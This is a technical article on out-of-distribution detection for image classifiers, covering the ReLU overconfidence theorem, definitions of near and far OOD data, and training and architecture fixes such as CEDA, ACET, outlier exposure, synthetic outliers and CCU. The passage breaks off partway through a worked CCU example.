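# Near and far out-of-distribution inputs, and what fixes for overconfidence at infinity can and cannot do

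## What it means for an input to be near or far from the training data

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. Engineers train it on labelled examples and usually measure its accuracy on other images from the same source. In use, it also receives images unlike these, such as a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier, a photograph taken through a dirty lens, or static from a broken camera. It still assigns each of them to one of its classes, often with a probability close to 1. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying such images so that a person or a second system can look at them.

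In a very common type of network, confidence tends to 1 as an input is scaled up without limit, and researchers have found several modifications that provably prevent this. But a working classifier is more likely to meet a photograph of something that resembles its training classes than an image multiplied by a million, and a proof about infinitely distant inputs may have little bearing on that photograph. Much therefore depends on what "far from the training data" means, and researchers use the phrase in several ways.

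### Confidence as a detector

For an input x and K classes, a classifier computes K numbers, the logits f_1(x), …, f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / (exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))),

and the largest of these is the classifier's confidence. It cannot fall below 1/K, the value for a classifier with no preference among its classes. Only the gaps between logits matter, because a constant added to every logit cancels out of the fraction.

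An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Two distributions can differ and still overlap almost everywhere, so "different" needs a more precise meaning. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the second version of a standard benchmark, noted that earlier papers had left OOD undefined. It defined a distribution as OOD, roughly, if nearly all of its probability sits in a region of labelled inputs where the training distribution has next to none. Its example is an animal classifier, whose training distribution gives zero probability to a picture of a car with the label "car".

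This definition does not measure distance from the training data, so for a classifier of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, an image of a leopard and an image of a house number are equally OOD.

An OOD detector gives each input a score and rejects those on the wrong side of a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the model's confidence, and *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, lists it as the most basic baseline. Two statistics measure how well a score works. To illustrate both, suppose five ID images get confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60, and five OOD images get 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40.

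AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The five ID images and five OOD images form 25 pairs. The top three ID images score higher than all five OOD images, the fourth scores higher than four of them, and the last scores higher than two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 84%. A score that couldn't distinguish ID from OOD inputs would have an AUROC of 50%.

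FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is low enough to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID images, accepting 95% means accepting all of them. The threshold is therefore 0.60, and the detector accepts three of the five OOD images, for an FPR@95 of 60%. If the one ID image that scored 0.60 had scored 0.82, AUROC would rise only from 84% to 92%, while FPR@95 would fall from 60% to 20%. A few ID images with low scores can therefore have a large effect on FPR@95.

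Published FPR@95 values also may not be comparable, because papers differ in which class they count as positive. Yang and colleagues count ID inputs as positive, as above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example, that requires rejecting every image that scores 0.90 or lower, including two of the five ID images, so the same ten scores give an FPR@95 of 40%. AUROC is 84% under either convention.

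### Why confidence tends to 1 along a ray

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved the result about infinitely distant inputs for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs max(0, t), which is t if t is positive and zero otherwise.

If we fix which hidden units in such a network are on and which are off, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Composing maps of this kind gives another map of the same kind. So on each region of inputs that share an on/off pattern, the whole network is a single affine function, f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row per class. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so there are finitely many regions. Each region is an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit, and is therefore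 convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. All this carries over to convolutional and residual layers, to average and max pooling, and to the "leaky" variant of the ReLU.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The point αx travels outward along a ray from the origin and crosses from region to region. It cannot go on crossing forever, because with finitely many regions it would have to re-enter one that it had left, and convexity rules that out. Beyond some α the ray stays in a last region, with one V and one a. There the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

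f_k(αx) − f_l(αx) = α (v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l),

where v_k is the k-th row of V. The offsets a_k and a_l stay fixed while the other term grows in proportion to α. Let m be the class whose row has the largest product v_m·x. Its lead over every other class grows without bound. Its probability is 1 / (1 + S), where S adds up exp(−lead) over the other classes, so S shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

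The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest product. If their rows of V differ, they tie only when x lies on the hyperplane (v_k − v_l)·x = 0, and such inputs have measure zero. Identical rows would tie for every x, so the theorem's one condition is that V has no two identical rows in any region. Under this condition, for almost every input x, the confidence at αx tends to 1 as α goes to infinity.

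Hein and colleagues found it hardly imaginable that normal training would produce identical rows, except in a network with constant output, and they knew of no way to force a network to have them. Identical rows still show what a fix has to achieve. If the two leading rows are identical in some outer region, the gap between those two classes' scores stops growing, and confidence along rays that eventually stay in that region settles at a value below 1 (at 1/2 if the offsets are also equal).

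The simplest example has two classes and a one-dimensional input, with logits x and 0. The gap between the logits is x, and the confidence for positive x is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)): 0.73 at x = 1, 0.993 at x = 5, and 0.99995 at x = 10. If the training data all lie between −1 and 1, they provide no evidence about x = 10, yet the classifier is nearly certain there. A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide the logits by a constant, the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the classifier still reaches 0.99995 at x = 100, so the overconfidence has only moved farther out. Hein and colleagues make the same point about temperature in general, and add that an option to reject doubtful inputs does not help either.

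They also proved that some classifiers behave well. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps, exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), one centred on each training point x_i. Far from all the training points every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and every class gets a probability near 1/K. Their theorem puts a number on "far". Each probability lies within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training point reaches

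(1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A measures how much the weights of two classes can differ in total. Take γ = 1, A = 10, ten classes and ε = 0.01: a distance of 2.16 is enough to hold every probability between 0.09 and 0.11. The ReLU theorem comes with no such figure. It guarantees that some α exists and leaves its size open.

Hein and colleagues measured how much an input must be scaled up before an ordinarily trained classifier becomes 99.9% confident. They generated images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest factor that produced this confidence, over 10,000 trials. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles), 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (its hundred-class counterpart), and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers cut from street photographs). Overconfidence "at infinity"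 can thus appear after quite modest scaling, although most of these scaled-up inputs are no longer images because their pixel values exceed the permitted range.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

The theorem covers only inputs scaled toward infinity. Noise images are a separate case, though Hein and colleagues also describe them as far from the training data. They made half of their noise images by scrambling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixels at random, then blurred them all and stretched their contrast back to the normal range. These images don't look like photographs, but their pixels have ordinary values.

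Benchmark designers use "far-OOD" for real images from another domain, such as a house number or a close-up of fabric shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. "Far" refers to their content and style, not to a large norm. A handwritten digit, for example, is mostly black background, so in raw pixel values it lies closer to the origin than most CIFAR-10 photographs do.

The last group is images close to the training data, which includes two cases that call for opposite responses. A leopard shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier is near-OOD, an example of semantic shift. Its class is new, though it resembles the cats and dogs in the training set, and the detector should reject it. A blurred photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift. The image looks unusual, but "dog" is still the right answer, so a detector that rejects every unusual image would wrongly reject it. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted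 images as in-distribution because the original label still applies.

One might expect confidence to fall as inputs get stranger. For the network that Hein and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, it did not:

| Input to the CIFAR-10 classifier | Mean confidence | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | – | – |
| Noise images | 0.825 | 82.7% | 81.8% |
| SVHN house numbers (far-OOD) | 0.800 | 85.0% | 78.3% |
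| CIFAR-100 images (near-OOD) | 0.764 | 85.6% | 71.5% |

Noise was the hardest of the three for the confidence score, though any person would reject it at once. The differences are small and come from one architecture, so the order may not mean much. But inputs that look far from the training data to a person were plainly not always easy for this classifier, and an improvement on noise need not carry over to CIFAR-100.

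### Winkens and colleagues' measure of nearness

The terms "near" and "far" entered the field around 2020. Zhang and colleagues credit Ahmed and Courville for the grouping they use. The fullest early treatment is by Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They called a test near-OOD when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions are meaningfully similar and far-OOD when the two are unrelated. In their medical example, a system that detects diseases will often see patients with an atypical combination of conditions (near), and much less often the output of a completely broken sensor (far). They judged near cases to be more common in practice, but gave no counts from a deployed system.

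It is hard to measure how similar two sets of images are. One objection to raw pixel distance is that it recognises only nearly identical images as similar. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) add in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an image can be close to the rest in pixel space but far from them in the features that a network has learned. Researchers in a neighbouring field counted how many test classes were new, but that ignores what the classes look like.

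Winkens and colleagues measured confusion instead. They merged the familiar and the unfamiliar dataset, keeping all the labels of both, and trained five networks on the merged set. They then took held-out images from the unfamiliar dataset and recorded, for each image, the total probability that the five networks on average gave to the familiar classes. The mean of this over the images, with a logarithm applied, is the confusion log probability, or CLP:

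CLP = log( mean over unfamiliar images x of Σ_k c_k(x) ),

where k runs over the familiar classes and c_k(x) is the averaged probability of class k. If three images give 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 to the familiar classes, the mean is 0.10 and the CLP, with natural logarithms, is −2.3. Values near zero mean near-OOD, and large negative values mean far-OOD. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, leopards from CIFAR-100 come out at −1.93, or about a 15% chance of confusion, and oak trees at −5.34, about half a percent.

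The usual labels fit whole datasets less neatly. House numbers range from −12.1 to −7.6 against CIFAR-10, which is clearly far. CIFAR-10 images shown as outliers to a CIFAR-100 classifier range from −4.5 to −2.6, which is near. When CIFAR-100 images are the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the classes range from −7.4 to −0.8, and Winkens and colleagues labelled the pair "near and far". Most later papers treat this pair as the standard example of near-OOD. An AUROC for it averages over classes as different as pickup trucks, which a CIFAR-10 classifier could easily confuse with trucks, and oranges, which resemble nothing in its training set.

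Their own detector shows why the breakdown matters. They first used contrastive training, in which a network learns to match two altered copies of the same image (cropped or recoloured, say) and tell them apart from copies of other images. This was meant to preserve details that aren't needed to predict the class labels. They then trained the network on the labels, fitted a Gaussian distribution to its features for each class, and flagged images to which every Gaussian gave a low density. AUROC was 78.3% on the near pair, 92.9% on the mixed pair and 99.5% on house numbers, against 77.1%, 86.4% and 89.9% for plain confidence. The gain was almost ten points on the far test and about one point on the near test.

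Compared with the same Gaussian detector without contrastive training, the gain was mostly at the near end of the mixed pair, where AUROC rose 18 points for images with a CLP between −5 and 0. Some of the full method's improvement came from label smoothing, which trains toward slightly softened targets. On the near pair, the Gaussian detector scored 63.9% with a conventionally trained network, 74.1% with label smoothing alone, 72.1% with contrastive training alone, and 78.3% with both. The full method still mistook pickup trucks and buses for automobiles and trucks, the confusions that are hardest according to CLP.

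Computing CLP requires labelled examples of the unfamiliar classes, so it can be used to score a benchmark but not a single image that arrives in deployment. The score also depends on how well the five networks learned the merged set. CLP doesn't set the boundary between near and far, which has to be chosen separately. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) sets it at an absolute value of 6.5. It labels a pair of datasets far if the pair's whole range lies above that value, near if the whole range lies below, and both if the range straddles it. This rule gives the three ranges above the same labels that Winkens and colleagues chose.

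### Definitions that disagree

Instead of computing CLP, most later authors separate near-OOD from far-OOD data by rules, which differ between papers. Yang and colleagues (2022) call data near-OOD if they show only semantic shift, and far-OOD if they also show an obvious change of style or domain. Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a similar rule for CIFAR. For ImageNet, whose thousand classes are too varied for a clean semantic boundary, they instead called a dataset near if existing detectors did badly on it and far if they did well. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same two criteria. Near-OOD data are therefore harder to detect than far-OOD data by definition on ImageNet, while on CIFAR this is an empirical finding.

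*MultiOOD* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of video clips, defines near and far by which dataset the inputs come from. Classes held out from the same dataset are near, and classes from any other dataset are far. Read literally, this definition makes CIFAR-100 far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier. It also groups together tasks of very different difficulty. The plain confidence score reached an AUROC of 95.7% on one of the benchmark's near-OOD tests and 67.6% on another.

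*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near-OOD images as semantically or visually closer to the training classes. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) requires near-OOD inputs to have both similar labels and similar style. It also adds an even closer category, "adjacent" OOD, in which the same face may appear in the training data with one expression and in the test data with another. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) has an "extreme" category beyond far-OOD. The choice of definition affects which results count as progress. According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), the images of rooms, scenes and textures that many CIFAR papers test on are mostly far-OOD, and near-OOD classes matter more for safety-critical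 systems.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, doubt that a sharp line separates in-distribution from OOD images. They argue that some images with new labels are so close in meaning to the training data that calling them OOD is arbitrary, and they compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. They graded test images separately by semantic shift and by covariate shift. Most detectors improved markedly as the semantic shift grew. Some also tended to reject images when only the covariate shift became large, which is the mistake with the blurred dog.

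## Training a classifier to be unsure about noise images

The proof that confidence tends to 1 along a ray requires inputs that can grow without limit. Image pixel values lie in a fixed range, from 0 to 1 after the usual rescaling, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues took advantage of this in the same 2018 paper. They knew of no way to remove the overconfidence from a ReLU network everywhere, but they could train the network to be unsure about images within the permitted range that look nothing like the training data, using noise as examples.

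### CEDA: noise in every batch

The method needs a source of images that almost never produces a member of the training classes. Random noise qualifies, since the chance that random pixels form a handwritten digit is practically zero. The training loss then has two parts:

(1/N) Σ_i L_CE(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ · E[ L_out(f, Z) ].

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy, −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y_i, averaged over the N training images. In the second part, Z is a random noise image, and L_out(f, z) = max_k log p_k(z) is the log of the network's confidence on it. With ten classes, L_out is −0.19 at a confidence of 0.825 and falls to its minimum of −2.30 when every class has probability 0.1. The constant λ sets the weight of the second part. Hein and colleagues used λ = 1, which made half of every batch noise, and called the method confidence enhancing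 data augmentation (CEDA).

They trained on the same noise they used for testing, a blurred mixture of scrambled training images and random pixels. Scrambling keeps a photograph's colours but destroys their arrangement, so colour alone is little help to the network in recognising noise. Unblurred noise changes abruptly from one pixel to the next, whereas photographs mostly vary smoothly. The blur, a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 2.5 pixels, gives the noise some of this smoothness.

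CEDA lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence on new noise images from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes. But when Hein and colleagues slightly altered each noise image to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, mean confidence rose to 0.985.

### ACET: searching around each noise image

Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) addresses this by replacing the noise term with its worst case in a neighbourhood:

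E[ max over u with ‖u − Z‖_∞ ≤ 0.3 of L_out(f, u) ].

The condition on u means that no pixel value may differ from the noise image by more than 0.3, almost a third of the full range. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Hein and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, the standard method in adversarial training. Each step computes how each pixel of the noise image affects the network's confidence, moves the pixels by 0.0075 in the direction that raises it, and returns any pixel that has moved more than 0.3 from its starting value to that limit. The network trains on the image that results after 40 steps. Because these steps are repeated for every noise image in every batch, ACET takes about as much compute as adversarial training.

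The altered images still look like noise, so ACET does not directly constrain how the network behaves on photographs. Any effect on real images has to come from generalisation.

For testing, Hein and colleagues used a stronger search of 200 steps. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 in each of the three ways and compared the share of unfamiliar images that it accepted (FPR@95):

| Input to the CIFAR-10 classifier | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
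|---|---|---|---|
| Noise images | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| SVHN house numbers | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| LSUN classrooms | 66.7% | 68.0% | 67.7% |
| ImageNet photographs, classes similar to CIFAR-10 removed | 69.8% | 70.4% | 67.8% |

The LSUN images were photographs of classrooms from a large collection of scenes. The search around each noise image fixed the overconfidence on altered noise, but on house numbers most of the improvement came from CEDA, and the search added about three points.

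On the three sets of ordinary photographs, neither method meaningfully lowered confidence. Mean confidence on CIFAR-100 images was 0.764 with both ordinary training and ACET. Hein and colleagues give no spread across training runs, so a difference of one or two points in these rows probably means nothing. The extra training did not reduce accuracy, with a test error of 8.87% for ordinary training and 8.44% for ACET.

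### What separates the successes from the failures

If CIFAR-100 were the only failure, it would be natural to conclude that noise training helps on far-OOD images and not on near-OOD ones. The classrooms do not fit. They contain none of CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, and most benchmark designers would call them far-OOD, yet the result for them is as flat as for CIFAR-100. The classifiers trained on other datasets help to explain why:

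| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 34.8% | 14.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 35.0% | 13.9% |
| SVHN | LSUN classrooms | 32.4% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothing) | 12.1% | 0.3% |
| MNIST | EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 86.5% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 86.0% |
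| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 88.7% | 88.1% |

The same classroom images that the CIFAR-10 classifier could not reject were almost trivial for the house-number classifier to reject, so the difficulty depends on how they relate to the training images.

Hein and colleagues observed that confidence is harder to reduce when the test images have a similar structure to the training images. Nearly every row fits this. There was no gain when photographs were tested against photographs, and a gain of six points when handwritten letters were tested against handwritten digits. The gains were large when the two kinds of image differed, as with photographs against house numbers or clothing against digits.

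A plausible explanation is that a network can separate its training images from blurred noise by any feature that the images have and the noise lacks. A classifier of photographs could use sharp edges and natural textures, which classroom images also have. A classifier of house numbers may use the strokes of digits, which classroom images lack. Hein and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not explain why the CIFAR classifiers treat house numbers like noise, since house numbers also have edges. Perhaps house-number images are smooth and blurry enough to resemble the blurred noise.

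Differences in room for improvement do not explain the pattern, because the CIFAR-10 classifier had more room to improve and did not. It wrongly accepted about 70% of the unfamiliar photographs, compared with about 34% for the house-number classifier.

ACET also helped with adversarial examples, which are much closer to real images than noise is. These are test images with changes, often too small for a person to notice, that an optimiser has chosen to mislead the classifier. Although none of the training noise resembles them, ACET reduced the share accepted from 100% to 27.9% for the SVHN classifier and from 100% to 59.0% for the CIFAR-10 classifier, which Hein and colleagues called somewhat unexpected. The success was only partial. For CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 3.4% to 51.2%, so the classifier went from being more confident on adversarial examples than on nearly all real images to separating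 the two no better than chance.

### The scaling test: the fault moves outward

An ACET network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies and the network's confidence must tend to 1 along almost every ray. Training can change only how far along the ray the network becomes highly confident. Hein and colleagues measured this by repeating their search for the factor by which noise must be scaled up to make a classifier 99.9% confident. They also clipped the scaled images back to the permitted pixel range and counted how many still got a confidence above 95%.

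| Training set | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Overconfident after clipping, ordinary | Overconfident after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10^15 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

For CIFAR-10, the median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3. ACET delayed the overconfidence but did not remove it, as Hein and colleagues acknowledged. They concluded that only a change of architecture could remove it.

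The size of the delay varied enormously. On MNIST, the factor is so large that the fault no longer matters in practice. With ten classes, 99.9% confidence requires the leading logit to be about 9 above the others, if the others are equal. If that lead is reached only at a factor of 3 × 10^15, it grows on average by about 3 × 10^−15 per unit of the factor. In effect, training produced a network in which the leading rows of V are almost identical along most of the rays tested, and the theorem fails when those rows are identical.

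Training did not delay overconfidence at all for CIFAR-100, but it cut the share of overconfident images after clipping from 99.8% to zero. Multiplying uniform noise by 8 and clipping it sets about seven in eight pixel values to the maximum, which leaves a nearly white picture with dark specks. Such pictures are still valid images, and the CIFAR-100 classifier had learned to be unsure about them without becoming any less confident on the same images before clipping. Low confidence inside the permitted range therefore does not carry over to the region that the theorem describes. For SVHN, the median factor nearly doubled, but half of the clipped images remained overconfident.

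### Real photographs in place of noise

At about the same time, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed a nearly identical loss with a different source of outliers. They used a large and varied collection of real images. Their extra term for an outlier x′ is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution,

−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′),

which, like L_out, is lowest when every class gets a probability of 1/K. If one of ten classes gets 0.825 and the other nine share the rest equally, the term is 3.57, against a minimum of 2.30.

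Hendrycks and colleagues first trained a classifier normally, then trained it for ten more epochs (passes through the training set) with the extra term at a weight of 0.5, which they chose using separate validation data. For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Averaged over all their test sets, FPR@95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and from 62.7% to 38.5% for the CIFAR-100 classifier. AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% and from 73.1% to 87.9%, respectively. Their FPR@95 figures are not comparable with those of Hein and colleagues because they count outliers as the positive class.

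Hendrycks and colleagues had also tried using images distorted with noise as outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern and became no better at detecting anything new. This appears to contradict the large gains that Hein and colleagues found on house numbers, but Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to real images, whereas Hein and colleagues built smooth images out of noise. Hendrycks and colleagues also reported their result only in a brief remark, without figures. Memorisation is at least a good description of what happened to CEDA, which was unsure about noise but almost certain about slightly altered noise. It would also explain the flat results on photographs.

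Real outliers remove this shortcut. A network can't tell a web photograph of a chair from a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck by checking for edges and textures, so it has to rely on something closer to the content. Using 80 Million Tiny Images also helped, because it contains the pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues had to remove those pictures before training, and the remaining images were very similar in style to the near-OOD test images. It would be hard to assemble a more favourable set of outliers for a CIFAR classifier.

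The gains also extended to images that did not resemble the outliers. A house-number classifier exposed to the same natural images could detect emojis and letters from street photographs. But the headline figures are averages over test sets at very different distances from the training data, and an average of 9.5% could include one hard set with a much higher value.

According to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), detectors trained on real outliers tend to overfit the covariate shift between the familiar images and the outliers. If the outliers come from a source with different cameras, cropping or compression, the network can learn to recognise the source. It then does well on test sets that also come from elsewhere but badly on new classes photographed in the familiar style. One remedy is to mix unlabelled familiar images into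 the outlier set, so that an image's source no longer indicates whether it is an outlier.

In *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024) trained on real outliers and scored images by their energy, −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)), which is low when at least one logit is large and therefore low for most familiar images. They added a penalty on the gradient of this score with respect to the image. Near a training image the score changes by roughly the gradient times the displacement, so a small gradient means that a slightly altered image gets almost the same score. The penalty has the same goal as ACET's 40-step search around each outlier, but it doesn't require finding the worst case. They applied it only to images that the network already scored correctly, because on other images it would make the error more stable.

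Sharifi and colleagues reported an FPR@95 four percentage points lower than that of the best earlier method in their ImageNet experiment. They justify the penalty by assuming that familiar and unfamiliar images are well separated, so the area around a familiar image most likely contains no unfamiliar ones. This is reasonable when a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 is tested on house numbers, but most doubtful when the unfamiliar images closely resemble familiar ones, as pickup trucks resemble trucks.

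### Synthetic outliers near the class boundary

If noise is too far from the training data to teach a classifier about near-OOD images, and suitable real outliers are hard to collect, one can try to generate outliers that are only slightly unfamiliar. In 2018, Lee and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network, an image generator trained in competition with a second network. In 2022, Du and colleagues introduced Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), which generates features instead of images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features and samples from the low-probability regions. Their 2023 method, DreamOOD, turns such samples into images with a diffusion model, the kind of generator behind most text-to-image systems.

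Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, search explicitly for the boundary between classes. They train an image encoder whose features a diffusion model can turn back into pictures. For each training image, they move its feature in small steps in the direction that most increases the classification error, and count the steps until the predicted class changes. They keep the 5% of features that need the fewest steps, move those two steps past the boundary, and use Stable Diffusion to generate 1,000 pictures per class from the results. They then train a new classifier to classify the real images and to give the generated ones, which serve as outliers, a different energy.

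With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, average FPR@95 was 10.7%, compared with 40.3% for DreamOOD, 80.2% for plain confidence and 87.4% for the generative adversarial network. The five test sets were house numbers, scenes and textures, which are far-OOD for this classifier. Liao and colleagues tested near-OOD detection on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, using NINCO and SSB-hard, two sets of images from classes that resemble ImageNet's. FPR@95 fell from 67.2% with DreamOOD to 64.9%, and AUROC rose from 82.1% to 85.3%, with almost all of the AUROC gain coming from SSB-hard. On the far-OOD sets for the same classifier, FPR@95 fell from 38.8% to 35.4%. The near-OOD gain is small, and the method still accepts nearly two thirds of the near-OOD images.

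This may be because the boundary lies between two known classes. Moving from "cat" towards "dog" produces an ambiguous animal, while a leopard may lie in a different direction. Liao and colleagues noticed a related problem. When they pushed features further past the boundary, the pictures gradually turned into members of another class, and detection got worse.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid this by removing the subject of a photograph and keeping its surroundings. For a picture of a panda, a multimodal language model lists the other things in view, such as bamboo or a railing. A diffusion model then redraws the picture around those things, guided by the energy score of an ordinary classifier, until the panda is gone. They used 50,000 of these pictures to fine-tune a detector based on CLIP, a model trained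 to match images with text. The detector compares each image with the names of the known classes and with "negative labels", which name things outside those classes.

Compared with the same kind of detector without the synthetic pictures, FPR@95 fell from 25.7% to 17.1% on far-OOD images and from 74.7% to 71.7% on near-OOD images. The gain was larger on far-OOD images even though Li and colleagues designed their outliers to lie close to the training data. Their near-OOD AUROC of 77.6% was also below the 82.2% of a conventional classifier trained on all of ImageNet, which they attribute to that classifier's much larger training set.

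The strongest claims for near-OOD images come from *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, which creates outliers as features without generating images. For each class, it finds the directions in which the training features vary least, because a small move in such a direction produces an unusual feature. It then moves from the class centre along one of these directions until the result is more unusual than 95% to 99% of held-out training features. The paper tests the method on dog breeds absent from training, defective industrial parts, unfamiliar eye diseases, and digits in swapped colours, although a recoloured digit keeps its label and would usually be classed as a covariate shift. Average AUROC was 93.5%, against 86.2% for VOS and 92.0% for the best competing method.

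An appendix reports a repeat of the training with five random seeds, in which the average results are worse on three of the four tests. FPR@95 for the dog breeds is 24%, compared with 0% in the main results, and the AUROC averaged over all four tests is 91.4%, which no longer beats the best rival. The appendix also includes the standard CIFAR tests. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, the full method accepted 72.5% of the unfamiliar images, while using outliers drawn from plain Gaussians, as in VOS, reduced this to 49.0%. With the two datasets swapped, the figures were 89.5% and 80.0%.

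## Classifiers with a built-in test for unfamiliar inputs: CCU and ProoD

Noise training and outlier exposure (OE) don't change a network's architecture, so its confidence still tends to 1 along almost every ray. Two later methods, both co-authored by Hein, change the architecture by adding a component that estimates how likely an input is to be familiar. They use this estimate to lower the classifier's confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

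Let q_k(x) be the network's probability for class k on the assumption that x is familiar, and let π(x) be the estimated probability that it is. An unfamiliar input gives no reason to prefer one class to another, so in that case every class gets 1/K. The output combines the two cases:

p_k(x) = q_k(x) · π(x) + (1/K) · (1 − π(x)).

Suppose a ten-class network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99. With π = 0.95 the final confidence is about 0.95, and with π = 0.02 it is 0.12.

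The formula multiplies the amount by which confidence exceeds 1/K by π(x). This never changes which class has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. The confidence also can't exceed 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · π(x), whatever the network outputs, so proving that π(x) is small also proves that the confidence is low. If π(x) is the same for every image, confidence ranks the images as before and AUROC doesn't change. The extra component therefore improves detection only for inputs that it can itself distinguish from the training data.

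### CCU: comparing two densities

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, calculated π(x) from two probability densities, p_in for familiar images and p_out for all others. They assumed that the two kinds are equally common, in which case Bayes' rule gives

π(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x)).

The method is called Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). Each density is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps with adjustable centres and widths. The first mixture models the training images, and the second models 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of web images that OE also uses. The network and both mixtures are trained together. Apart from the terms that fit the mixtures, the loss is the same as OE's if π(x) equals 1 everywhere.

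Gaussian mixtures are crude models of images, but Meinke and Hein preferred them to generative networks because a mixture's density far from the data is easy to calculate. By contrast, several kinds of generative network assign high densities to images far from their training data. The mixtures measure distance after rescaling each direction in pixel space by how much the training images vary along it, so a kind of change that is rare in those images counts as large.

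The guarantee has one condition, which is that every bump in p_out must be wider than every bump in p_in. (During training, Meinke and Hein kept them at least twice as wide.) A one-dimensional example shows why this matters. Let p_in be a single bump with a standard deviation of 1 and p_out a single bump with a standard deviation of 2, both centred at zero. Then p_in/p_out = 2 · exp(−0.375x²), which falls quickly as x grows:

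| x | π(x) | Confidence if the network is certain (K = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.104 |

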